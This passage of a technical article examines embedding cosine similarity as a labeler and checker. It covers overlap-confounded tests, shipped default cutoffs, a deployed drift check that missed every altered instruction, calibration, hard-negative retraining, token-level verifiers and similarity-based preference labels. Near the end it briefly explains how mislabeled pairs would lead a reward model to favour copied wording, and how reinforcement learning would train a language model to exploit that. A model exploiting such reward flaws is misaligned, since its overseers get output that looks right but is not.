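Comparing cells along a row checks the test itself. Within a row, the decision stays the same and only the overlap changes, so an encoder sensitive to wording should separate the cells easily. All nine configurations did, with AUROCs of 0.975 to 1.000. When Frias narrowed the difference in overlap to between 0.08 and 0.16, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93. Cosine similarity seems to change gradually with the number of shared words.

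The full set has 10 anchors for each of two tasks, or 80 pairs in total. The first task is to judge whether two hypotheses agree, and the second is to judge whether a rewritten instruction still respects a constraint. Frias matched the overlap for each anchor before loading any encoder, so no model's scores could influence the choice of sentences. An earlier handwritten set was not properly matched. Within one overlap level, the average Jaccard index was 0.72 for one class and 0.52 for the other. A team should therefore measure the overlap in each cell before it runs an encoder.

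Teams that already have labeled pairs may not need to write new ones. *MahaParaphrase* (2025), a collection of Marathi sentence pairs, sorts both paraphrases and non-paraphrases into five bands of word overlap, so a tester can compare the two classes within a band. *Computation Over Geometry* (Jiaqi Deng, 2026) builds a similar test from Quora questions. Each anchor question appears twice, once with a duplicate and once with a non-duplicate that has about the same word overlap. Word overlap alone scores an AUROC of 0.52 on this set, close to the 0.5 that a fair set should give.

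### Encoder scores at equal overlap

On the balanced set, the nine configurations that had looked worse than blind had stratified AUROCs between 0.440 and 0.815. The median was 0.740 for hypotheses and 0.728 for constraints. The configuration from the production system that Frias audited, a nomic encoder with its vectors cut to 256 coordinates, scored 0.535 for hypotheses and 0.440 for constraints. Restoring the full vectors didn't help much: the hypothesis score fell to 0.490 and the constraint score rose to 0.550.

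The two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, did considerably better on the comparison that matters most to a labeler, which is between a full reversal and a paraphrase when both have an overlap of about 0.72. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.90 across the two tasks. Some encoders can therefore detect a reversed decision, although the naive test didn't show this.

Each of those figures comes from only 10 reversals and 10 paraphrases, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the highest is 0.73 to 1.00. Deng ran a larger test of 19 encoders on 900 English pairs from PAWS-X, a benchmark whose non-paraphrases often contain the same words in a different order. With overlap matched between the classes, typical encoders scored 0.55 to 0.65, and the best, a bge encoder trained for Chinese, reached only 0.70. On Quora questions, also matched for overlap, two English bge encoders and a MiniLM scored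 between 0.81 and 0.83.

The score at equal overlap therefore depends heavily on how the non-matches differ from the anchor. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found the same unevenness in two recent embedding models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. Both models almost always placed a paraphrase closer to the anchor than a distractor that named a different entity, but they performed poorly when the distractor changed only a relation or an attribute such as color. A team checking cooking answers would learn little from a test made of negations if most of its wrong answers give the wrong temperature. It needs to test the kinds of changes that occur in its own data and report the results for each kind separately.

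### Default cutoffs in released software

Many teams never choose a threshold because their software comes with one. LlamaIndex's Embedding Similarity Evaluator passes an answer if its similarity to a reference is at least 0.8. GPTCache, which reuses a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one, has the same default. A filter in LangChain drops a document as redundant at 0.95. Frias also found cutoffs of 0.30 and 0.40 in code that manages agents' memory, and one of 0.85 in a vendor's advice on detecting when a text has drifted from its original meaning.

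Trying these five cutoffs with nine configurations on two tasks gives 90 combinations. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on agreements and on opposites, ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Even for an encoder with a good AUROC, the best cutoff for high-overlap pairs is much higher than the best one for low-overlap pairs. The two differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median difference of 0.26. Frias estimates that using a single cutoff for both lowers balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15.

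The LlamaIndex documentation gives an example of the problem in which "The sky is yellow" has a similarity of 0.918 to the reference "The sky is blue" with one encoder, and passes. The documentation warns that a high score doesn't always mean a correct answer, because the score mainly measures relevance. In Frias's tests, the answer grader accepted 42.5 to 85 percent of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. In 20 to 90 percent of cases, the redundancy filter dropped a document that disagreed with the one it kept, without any warning.

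The developers' own tests could not have caught this. Frias looked through four test suites for these components and found no pair of items with the same wording but different decisions.

### A deployed check that approved everything

Frias also audited a check in a working system that rewrites instructions. The check is supposed to raise an alarm if a rewrite no longer means the same as the original. It defines drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity and raises the alarm when drift exceeds 0.4, so a rewrite passes if its cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.60.

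The test used 56 rewrites that changed the meaning of an instruction and 15 that preserved it. The check flagged none of them, so its balanced accuracy was exactly 0.5. One rewrite turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer it, and its cosine with the original was 0.9608. The lowest cosine for any rewrite that changed the meaning was 0.832, still well above the threshold.

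A higher cutoff would not have solved this. The faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so a cutoff strict enough to catch the study drug example would also reject the lowest-scoring faithful rewrites. Even when Frias chose the cutoff using the test data, balanced accuracy never rose above 0.58. The encoder did worst on weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", and on changed quantities. It came closer to chance on negations, with AUROCs of 0.433 and 0.442 on the test's two sets of rewrites.

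### Three repairs and a change of author

A developer who discovered this would probably try a better encoder first. Frias tested that and two other fixes on both sets of rewrites. The first set came from the project itself. A language model wrote the second in a separate session, without having seen the earlier texts or the code.

| Repair | Project's own rewrites | Separately written rewrites |
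|---|---|---|
| Switch to mxbai | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine cosine with the Jaccard index | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use an NLI model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

All three were near 0.5 on the separately written set. Mxbai had been one of the two best encoders on the balanced pairs, but the rewrites in this set had natural wording, and word overlap was again confounded with meaning.

The second repair, the one Frias had predicted would work, was a logistic model fitted to the balanced pairs. It used both cosine and overlap so that it could correct one for the other. In the project's own rewrites, the faithful versions had a Jaccard index between 0.11 and 0.50, while the altered ones averaged about 0.65, so low overlap helped identify faithful versions. In the other set, the faithful versions ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, and low overlap no longer helped. A team that tested only on its own texts would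 have released this repair at 0.750.

A balanced test set is good for comparing encoders, but it can't predict the labeler's error rate in use, because the mix of wording in real data may be different. To estimate that rate, a team needs a second sample drawn from its real data, preferably written by someone who had no part in building the labeler.

### Limits of the audit

The audit is small, with 10 pairs in each cell of the balanced set. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons between reversals and paraphrases at equal overlap were clearly better than chance. A single annotator labeled everything. The texts are short software and clinical instructions that one language model generated for one project, and the study included only one deployed system.

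These limits affect the finding about the confounder least. It rests on how word overlap lines up with the labels, which anyone can verify by counting words, and even a cautious calculation puts the probability of such a perfect inversion by chance at about 0.002. The conclusion about the deployed check also seems sound for that system and that kind of text, because the lowest score, 0.832, is well above 0.60. This one case doesn't show how often other teams' checks fail.

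The ranking of the encoders and the failure of the repairs are much less certain. The separately written set had only 10 faithful rewrites, so a different decision on one of them would change the accuracy on that class by 10 points. The confidence interval for the NLI model runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so it could still be a moderately useful check. The poor results at the five shipped cutoffs are intermediate in certainty, because they hold across nine configurations but all 90 combinations reuse the same 80 pairs.

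### From scores to a confusion table

To choose a cutoff, a team needs to count its errors. The documentation for Sentence Transformers, a widely used library of encoders, evaluates all-mpnet-base-v2 on 1,000 pairs of Quora questions. At a cutoff of 0.7715, it reports a precision of 65.81 percent (the share of accepted pairs that really are duplicates) and a recall of 87.89 percent (the share of duplicates that the labeler accepts). These figures imply the following counts:

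| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 283 | 39 | 322 |
| Other pairs | 147 | 531 | 678 |

The labeler is right on 283 of the 322 duplicates (87.9 percent) and 531 of the 678 non-duplicates (78.3 percent), so its balanced accuracy is 83.1 percent. But its precision is only 283/(283 + 147) = 65.8 percent, which means about a third of its "duplicate" labels are wrong.

The cutoff of 0.7715 maximizes F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. Maximizing plain accuracy on the same pairs gives a cutoff of 0.8352. The right cutoff depends on how the labels will be used. A team that deletes every pair it labels as a duplicate may care much more about precision than one that sends those pairs to a person for review.

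Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of true matches among all the pairs. If π is the base rate, then

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate]

In the Quora sample, 32.2 percent of pairs are duplicates, and the labeler's false positive rate is 147/678, or 21.7 percent. If the same labeler ran on 100,000 pairs of which only 1 percent were duplicates, it would correctly label 879 of the 1,000 duplicates, but it would also label about 21,465 of the 99,000 other pairs as duplicates. Its precision would drop to 3.9 percent, although its balanced accuracy would still be 83.1 percent.

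A quicker way to do this calculation is to multiply the odds of a match by the positive likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate (here 4.05). This gives the odds of a match after acceptance. At a base rate of 1 percent, odds of 1 to 99 become about 4 to 99. According to scikit-learn's *Class Likelihood Ratios to measure classification performance*, the ratio carries over between populations with different base rates, provided the model is the same. The pairs also have to be equally difficult. If most of the 99,000 non-matching pairs were about unrelated subjects, the encoder would reject far more of them and precision would be higher than 3.9 percent.

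Even so, the drop can be severe in practice. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, note that 99.99 percent of the pairs in a real matching task may be negatives. When they tested classifiers trained on Quora pairs at realistic proportions, average precision was 2.4 percent. A high share of negatives lowers the precision of a cosine cutoff by the same arithmetic.

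### Moving a cutoff to another encoder or dataset

The confusion table applies to only one encoder. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) applied the same cutoff of 0.8 to six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. People rated 24.5 percent of the pairs at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the study counts these as truly similar.

| Encoder | Pairs accepted at 0.8 | Precision | Precision after calibration |
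|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

A team that switched from all-mpnet to gte-base without changing its cutoff would accept almost five times as many pairs, most of them wrongly. The encoders rank the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 against the human ratings, but differ mainly in where their scores cluster. The same problem occurs with program code. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) fits a separate cutoff for each encoder, and the resulting cutoffs differ by a factor of 1.73.

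Calibration removes most of the difference between encoders. For each one, Tacheny fits an increasing function that converts a cosine s into an expected human rating. The simplest version is 1/(1 + e^(−(as + b))), where a and b come from 5,749 other rated pairs. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the 0.8 cutoff to these converted scores. Because the function is increasing, it preserves the order of the pairs, so a reversal that scores above a paraphrase before calibration still does afterwards, and the AUROC stays the same.

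The calibrated scores also depend on the ratings used to fit the calibration. On two other datasets, whose raters had followed different instructions, all-mpnet's calibrated scores differed from the human ratings by an average of 0.111 and 0.140. Its raw cosines differed by only 0.041 and 0.046, so calibrating this encoder on ratings made under different instructions increased its error.

Cutoffs set with human labels vary accordingly. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), people judged whether small word changes had preserved the meaning of a passage. At a cutoff of 0.98, they agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) uses a different encoder to match scientific hypotheses and sets its cutoff at 0.89, which gives an F1 of only 0.72. One wrong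 match in that paper shared the phrase "covert influence" with the correct hypothesis but made a different prediction. It scored 0.875, so GPTCache's default cutoff of 0.8 would have accepted it.

A cutoff can also go out of date while the encoder stays the same. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, studied systems that reuse old answers for similar questions. On two benchmarks with about 210,000 requests in total, a loose fixed cutoff returned wrong answers to 11 to 34 percent of requests. The base rate drifted in customer support traffic covering several years, so precision measured in one year may not hold in the next. Human reviewers also found many errors in the benchmarks' labels for the most similar pairs, so the true error rates are somewhat lower than measured. Test labels for pairs near the cutoff most need rechecking.

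The size of the test set limits the precision a team can claim. If a team wants 90 percent precision at a base rate of 1 percent, with the same recall as in the Quora example, the formula gives a maximum false positive rate of about 0.1 percent. To support that rate with 95 percent confidence, the team would need to test roughly 3,000 non-matching pairs from its own data without a single false acceptance.

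## Retraining the encoder to notice small changes in meaning

If an encoder misses edits that matter to a team, the team can train it on them, using negated and swapped sentences as hard negatives. This can greatly improve its scores on the kinds of edits in the training data. However, there is a theoretical argument that this can never fully work, because a single vector compared by cosine has no good way to represent negation or who did what to whom.

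### Why a sum loses the pairing

The argument comes from research on CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in the same space. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, start from a modest requirement: an image of a car and a dog should be closer to the captions "car" and "dog" than to captions for things that aren't there. They look for the vector that is most similar to the two parts and least similar to everything else. If the vectors of all the concepts roughly cancel out when added together, the best choice is the sum of the two parts, scaled to length 1:

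e(x₁x₂) ≈ (e(x₁) + e(x₂)) / ‖e(x₁) + e(x₂)‖

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, apply the same formula to text, where the parts are a sentence's main content words. Swapping the two temperatures in "Cook chicken to 165 °F and beef to 145 °F" leaves the parts unchanged. A sum is the same in any order, so both instructions get the same vector and a cosine of 1. The vector doesn't preserve which temperature belongs to which meat (the binding). Swapping roles also leaves the vector unchanged.

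Negation causes a different conflict. Kang and colleagues derive that the vector for "not x" must point in exactly the opposite direction to the vector for "x". But then "not x" and "not y" are only as similar as "x" and "y", because the two sign changes cancel. The negated pair should be more similar, since nearly everything in the world is neither x nor y.

Ralev and colleagues state the result for text under three assumptions: each sentence has one vector of length 1, the decision depends only on cosine, and the scorer cannot compare individual tokens. If the encoder also keeps sentences close to their parts, some pairs that differ only in binding, roles or negation cannot be separated from paraphrases by one fixed margin. The theorem proves only that such pairs exist, not that they are common. It is also informal, since its proof relies on the one for CLIP.

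### What the theorem leaves possible

The step from "close to the parts" to "equal to their sum" is weak because many other vectors are also close to the parts. Suppose an encoder reserves one coordinate for the pairing, with +0.3 for the correct cooking instruction and −0.3 for the swapped one, and shrinks the other coordinates to keep the length at 1. The cosine between the two instructions is then 1 − 2 × 0.3² = 0.82, while each instruction's similarity to its parts drops by less than 5 percent. A paraphrase with the right pairing would also have +0.3, so a similarity threshold could distinguish it from the swapped instruction.

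In *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, Lo (2026) restates the requirements for CLIP with explicit margins and shows that some arrangement of vectors meets them all. Any proof that encoders must fail therefore needs an extra condition.

In a simplified contrastive loss with one negative per example, learning which words go together (binding) can lower the loss by at most about p × log 2, where p is the share of negatives that contain the same words as the positive. If that share is one in 1,000, the gain is at most 0.0007, which may have little effect on training. This would explain why encoders learn so little about binding from ordinary training data, and why adding hard negatives might help.

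The retrained encoder must also keep paraphrases close together. If a caption and its swapped version both have a cosine of at least 1 − δ with a neutral list of the same words, their vectors can be at most 2√(2δ) apart. Lo measured the text encoders of 18 released image-caption models and found that captions and their swapped versions were only 25 to 35 percent as far apart as this limit allows. NegCLIP, which had trained on swapped captions, came closest to the limit.

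Some of the information that similarity scores miss is already in the vectors. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that a linear probe can recover from CLIP's text vectors which attribute belongs to which object. In *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), adding "not" to different concepts moved their text vectors in fairly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between the shifts. For these models at least, the problem lies as much in the scoring as in the encoder.

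### Four encoders trained on near-misses

Even if separation is possible, it may have drawbacks. Ralev and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each of four encoders. They trained the standard version on 100,000 examples based on Natural Questions, a set of search questions with matching passages. They trained the other on a mixture in which 19 percent of the examples had structural hard negatives, sentences that share most of their words with the original but change a negation, a binding or a spatial relation.

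They then tested both versions on NanoBEIR, a collection of small search tasks that neither had trained on. They scored the results with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant texts appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Encoder | Standard training | With structural negatives | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
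| GTE-small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

In return, the encoders gave clearly lower similarity scores to negated sentences and reversed spatial relations. The gain for binding was less clear, because the average similarity fell but the scores still overlapped with those of other pairs.

Ralev and colleagues see this as the trade-off that the geometry predicts, but their training examples suggest another explanation. Each structural example uses the original sentence as its own positive, so that similarity is already about 1 and the encoder can lower the training loss only by pushing the edited copy away. Nothing in these examples teaches it to keep a reworded sentence close, so it may simply have become more sensitive to any small edit. The comparison of scores can't rule this out because its positives are matching question-passage pairs, not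 paraphrases. The drop in retrieval performance is consistent across the four encoders, but each training run took only about four minutes, and the drop may be due more to this training recipe than to cosine similarity.

### Training on negated and hedged sentences

In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used more varied examples. They had GPT-3.5 write four negated versions of each of 31,000 sentences: one that negates the verb, one with a word such as "no" or "never", one with a prefix or suffix such as "un-", and one with an antonym. GPT-3.5 also wrote two hedged versions of each sentence, with words such as "probably". Pairing each negated version with each hedged version gave 248,000 triples, each containing the original sentence, a hedged version as the positive, and a negated version as the hard negative.

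Fine-tuning all-mpnet-base-v2 on these triples with a contrastive loss lowered the cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and a sentence saying there is no doubt about global warming rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

The main negation test was NevIR, which uses two documents that differ only in a negation and two queries, one for each document. An encoder has to rank the documents correctly for both queries, so guessing gives 25 percent. Retraining raised the score from 8.1 to 40.6 percent. Across 56 general tasks, the average fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but retrieval fell from 43.1 to 35.8 and clustering from 43.7 to 36.9, while classification improved.

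The hedged sentences seem to have limited the damage. On a smaller set of general tasks, the retrieval score was 48.5 for the original encoder, 30.9 after training without the hedged sentences, and 34.6 after training with them. Average scores on the negation tests were about the same with or without them.

For a labeler, though, the hedges could cause trouble, because training on them teaches the encoder that "I will probably go" is a good match for "I will go". In Frias's audit, weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", were among the edits the deployed check handled worst, and this kind of training might make them even harder to catch.

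The choice of training checkpoint also affects how much general search ability the encoder loses. In *Reproducing NevIR* (2025), an encoder fine-tuned on NevIR's 948 training pairs reached 50.1 percent on NevIR but scored only 0.06 on a general search test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the checkpoint by its average score on both tests avoided much of this loss. The search score was then 0.20, and the NevIR score, which measures sensitivity to negation, was only slightly lower at 48.9 percent.

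### Encoders trained on contradictions in 2026

One recent encoder learned to detect negation with almost no loss in its main retrieval task. Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, trained all-mpnet-base-v2 on 3.3 million synonym and term-definition pairs from WordNet and Wiktionary. Two of their versions differ only in whether training included rule-generated hard negatives. Including them raised the AUROC from 0.528 to 0.984 for telling correct definitions from negated ones. The share of terms with the right definition in the top ten fell slightly, from 0.657 to 0.651.

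The positives here use different words for the same meaning, unlike the structural examples in Ralev's experiment. Mohr and colleagues also put the hard negatives in a separate part of the loss. Adding them to the usual contrastive loss instead made the encoder much worse at separating matches from non-matches.

Fine-tuning also lowered recall on noun-phrase paraphrases, from 0.704 to 0.623 in the version with an AUROC of 0.984, and most of that loss also occurred without hard negatives. Recall on phrases such as "electric car", whose meaning depends on an unstated relation, fell most in the version that averages only the last layer. The AUROC result comes from a single training run on dictionary definitions, and rules produced the negations in both training and testing, so a labeler may not do as well on contradictions written by people or language models.

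Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, show how misleading generated contradictions can be. Their system keeps the original embedding and adds a second, trained representation that describes each text by a set of slots. The "clash" between texts q and d is

K(q, d) = (1/n) Σ a_q a_d ‖v_q − v_d‖²

where the sum runs over n slots, v is the value a text gives to a slot, and a is a number from 0 to 1 for how firmly it commits to that value. A search for contradictions ranks texts by cosine plus a multiple of K, so it looks for texts that are on the same subject but have different values.

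MOLDCAST scored above 0.92 on two benchmarks with contradictions written by GPT-4. Banerjee and Usbeck then replaced every query's trained representation with an average one, so that this part of the score no longer reflected a comparison of the two texts. MOLDCAST still kept 79 percent of its gain over cosine on one benchmark and 95 percent on the other, which shows that it had largely learned what GPT-4's contradictions look like.

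A fairer test uses real Wikipedia edits that change a fact, usually a number. Each sentence is the right answer to one query and the wrong answer to another, so style alone can't identify the right answer. The system has to rank the contradicting sentence above the one that the query paraphrases. Cosine did this for 1.2 percent of queries and MOLDCAST for 39.9 percent. This large improvement is still below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, because the contradiction has to outweigh cosine's strong tendency to rank the paraphrase higher.

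The trained values record which numbers a sentence contains but not their size, so they differ as much between 6 and 7 as between 6 and 90. This could suit a check for exact answers, where a close number is still wrong, but it probably wouldn't help recognize equal quantities in different units.

### Comparing texts token by token

Another option is to keep the encoder and drop the assumption that the scorer sees only one vector per text. A token similarity map uses the token vectors from before pooling. It is a table of the cosines between each token qᵢ in one text and each token cⱼ in the other:

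Mᵢⱼ = cos(qᵢ, cⱼ)

The simplest widely used score based on this map is MaxSim. It takes the highest value in each row, which is the best match for each token of the first text, and averages these values. (Search systems often add them up instead, as in *LEMUR* (2026).) Here is a map with invented values for the main words of the two cooking instructions, with the correct one in the rows and the swapped one in the columns:

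| | chicken | 145 | beef | 165 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **chicken** | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **165** | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| **beef** | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| **145** | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The highest value in every row is 0.95, so MaxSim is 0.95 despite the swap. MaxSim only checks whether each token in the first text has a good match somewhere in the second. This works well for search because a passage that covers all the words of a query is usually relevant. MaxSim can also miss an added "not". If the word appears only in the second text, no token in the first text needs to match it, so the score drops only if "not" changes the vectors of the words around it.

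The map itself shows the swap, because the matches for 165 and 145 are out of line with those for the meats. A small neural network can learn to recognize such patterns, and Ralev and colleagues trained several as verifiers, including a small transformer that processes the map in patches. With the encoder frozen, MaxSim was the best at reordering search results, but it gave near-misses scores close to those of identical texts. The transformer scored near-misses much lower, especially when they trained it together with the encoder.

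This test reports only average scores for near-misses. A labeler must also accept genuine paraphrases, and the test does not measure how often the verifier rejects them. The near-misses also came from the same procedure as the training examples. The gains depend on the type of edit, too. When Kang and colleagues trained a similar network on CLIP's maps of caption tokens and image patches, accuracy on a color-binding test rose from 63.1 to 95.7 percent, but on a negation test it rose only from 41.5 to 48.6 percent.

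### Retrain the encoder or add a verifier

The loss in retrieval matters most to a team that uses the same encoder to search for candidates and to label them. Such a team could keep the original for searching and use a retrained copy for labeling, but it would have to encode every text twice. The copy needs a new threshold, and its training data should include real paraphrases as positives. Retraining is reasonable if there are too many pairs for a slower check and most wrong matches involve a few known kinds of edits.

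If the errors are more varied, a separate verifier is probably safer. In *Reproducing NevIR*, fine-tuning on one negation dataset improved results on another only for the cross-encoder, which reads both texts together. The cross-encoder also scored about 75 percent on NevIR, compared with about 50 percent for the embedding encoder.

A verifier is practical because the encoder first narrows down the pairs. If the encoder passes on only the 100 nearest candidates for each of 100,000 prompts, the verifier has to check at most 10 million pairs instead of about five billion. The encoder's cutoff should be loose, since the verifier can't recover a match that the encoder has dropped. The first pass doesn't have to use embeddings. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes a biomedical system that finds possible contradictions by keyword search, keeps sentences with an explicit negation, and passes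 them to a classifier trained on medical entailment data. That filter would miss a contradiction with no negation word, such as "rose" in one sentence and "fell" in the other.

The verifier also has to be trained for the relation it checks. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026), an off-the-shelf reranker cut the share of retrieved arguments on the wrong side only from 39.7 to 38.5 percent, while fine-tuning the encoder cut it to 2 percent on held-out data of the same kind. A team that compares each response with a single reference answer has nothing to search for, so it can skip the first pass and run a suitable verifier on every pair.

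## Labeling preference pairs by similarity

To label a preference pair by similarity, a team needs a text it already approves of, such as an expert's answer to the prompt. An encoder embeds this text (the anchor, a) and the two candidate responses, y₁ and y₂. A program then computes the margin

m = cos(a, y₁) − cos(a, y₂)

and labels y₁ as chosen if m is positive and y₂ if it is negative.

This rule only ranks two candidates for the same anchor, so it needs no threshold, and it doesn't matter where a particular encoder's scores cluster. Contrastive training prepares an encoder for this kind of ranking. Wording still affects the ranking, and a near-copy of the anchor with a wrong number can rank first.

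### How well nearness predicts approval

In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested this rule on people's opinions about public issues. Their 11 datasets come from surveys in which participants rated AI-written statements, and from Remesh and Polis, two platforms where participants vote on each other's comments. Each test item is a triplet of a participant's own text (the anchor), a statement the participant liked more, and one they liked less. The encoder is right if it places the better-liked statement closer to the anchor.

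The datasets contain 1.46 million triplets from 1,462 participants, but 93 percent of the triplets come from a single Polis conversation. Blair and colleagues therefore average the accuracy over datasets, so that each dataset counts equally.

By this measure, four widely used encoders scored between 57.8 and 65.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best, sentence-T5-XL, would therefore mislabel about one pair in three. It also came first in a wider comparison of 25 existing models, ahead of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large (62.9 percent) and the much newer Voyage-4-large (60.5 percent).

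Nearness does carry some information about approval. Participants approved of the fifth of statements closest to their own text 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the most distant fifth. To explain this, Blair and colleagues split each embedding into two perpendicular parts, much as Li, Yu and colleagues do: s carries stance and values, and t carries the rest. If all embeddings have length 1, the margin between the preferred statement p and the other statement n is

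cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = sₐ · (sₚ − sₙ) + tₐ · (tₚ − tₙ)

The first product is the preference term and the second is the nuisance term. In this model, a person's approval depends only on the distance between the s parts. Cosine captures most of that through the preference term (it misses a correction for the lengths of sₚ and sₙ), but it also adds the nuisance term at full weight. In ordinary discussions this often does no harm, because people who share a view tend to share words, so the nuisance term favors the right statement because of its wording.

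### When wording and stance conflict

In one of their examples, a participant wants something to be "legal" because religion has "no place in politics". One candidate repeats the participant's text but changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The other keeps the stance but rewords it, arguing that legislation should remain "secular, without religious influence". The table gives each candidate's similarity to the participant's text under the original sentence-T5-XL and after the two repairs described below.

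| Candidate | Original encoder | Trained on hard triplets | Projection learned from votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite stance, same wording | 0.87 | 0.79 | −0.74 |
| Same stance, new wording | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The original encoder gives the candidate with the right stance a margin of −0.05, so the labeler would mark the opposite view as preferred. If the preference term were +0.10, the nuisance term would have to be −0.15. The example is imperfect because the second candidate never says that the thing should be legal, but it is clearly the one the participant would endorse.

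Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o write 875 such hard triplets from real participants' texts. The last column of the next table is calculated from their results and explained below.

| Encoder | Natural triplets (%) | Hard triplets (%) | Share of hard pairs at which labels reach 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 | 90% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 | 31% |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 6.3 | 17% |
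| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 8.2 | 16% |

Hard triplets tie word overlap to the wrong answer, as Frias's unbalanced test set did, so they show which term has the larger effect when the two conflict. That isn't enough to conclude, as Blair and colleagues do, that the apparent preference signal in natural data comes almost entirely from the nuisance term. The preference term could still contribute to the correct labels on natural triplets. The test is still realistic enough as a worst case for a labeler, since a response that copies most of a reference answer but gets the main point wrong is a common kind of bad answer.

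### From opinions to chatbot responses

All of these texts are opinions, and the labels are votes and ratings, not judgments of chatbot responses. The closest dataset is a survey on how chatbots should personalize their behavior, but its participants also rated statements about the subject, not responses. Accuracy on it ranged from 36.4 to 69.7 percent across the 25 models, a much wider spread than in the averages. The dataset is also small, with 100 participants and six statements.

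The split into two terms is algebraic, so it also applies to chatbot responses, but the percentages may differ. A good response has to be correct, complete and clear, not just agree with a stance, so there are more qualities the encoder can miss. However, two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often similar in style, which could shrink the nuisance term. A team can only learn the percentages for its own data by labeling a sample of pairs by hand and counting how often wording and quality conflict.

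### How many hard pairs it takes

Suppose a share h of a team's pairs behave like the hard triplets and the rest like the natural ones. If N is the accuracy on natural pairs and H the accuracy on hard pairs, then the accuracy over the whole dataset is

(1 − h) × N + h × H

This equals 50 percent when h = (N − 50)/(N − H). For BGE-large, that is 9.2/52.9, or about 17 percent. Of 1,000 pairs, 826 would be natural and 174 hard, and the encoder would label 489 of the natural pairs and 11 of the hard pairs correctly, for a total of 500. With a larger share of hard pairs, random labels would be more accurate. For sentence-T5-XL, the break-even share is 15.2/16.9, or about 90 percent, because its labels on hard pairs are close to random, while those from BGE-large are mostly wrong.

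A team using BGE-large shouldn't treat 17 percent as a safe limit, because 94 percent of the labels on hard pairs are wrong no matter how few hard pairs there are, and errors concentrated in one kind of pair do more damage than the same number scattered at random.

The standard reward model's training loss explains why. Suppose many training pairs compare a response that has the right meaning with one that copies the reference's wording, and a fraction q of the labels favor the right meaning. The loss is then lowest when the model scores the right meaning ln(q/(1 − q)) points higher. If 30 percent of the labels are wrong at random, q is 0.7 and the gap is +0.85, so the model still scores the right response higher, but by less than it should. With BGE-large's labels on hard pairs, q is 0.063 and the gap is −2.70, so the model learns to score copied wording well above the right meaning. More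 data of the same kind reinforces this error, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to exploit it.

An experiment by Blair and colleagues supports the first half of this argument. They trained sentence-T5-XL on hard triplets after swapping the labels in a random share of them:

| Labels swapped | Natural triplets (%) | Hard triplets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 80.0 |
| 10% | 68.5 | 77.1 |
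| 30% | 67.8 | 64.1 |
| 50% | 65.6 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 61.2 | 17.3 |

Random label errors made training less effective, but it still helped as long as most labels were right. With 50 percent of labels wrong, the encoder was about as good as before training, and with 90 percent wrong, it had learned the opposite of what it should. BGE-large's labels on hard pairs correspond to the last row. But this experiment trained an encoder, and a reward model might respond somewhat differently to the same errors.

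### Training on the conflict

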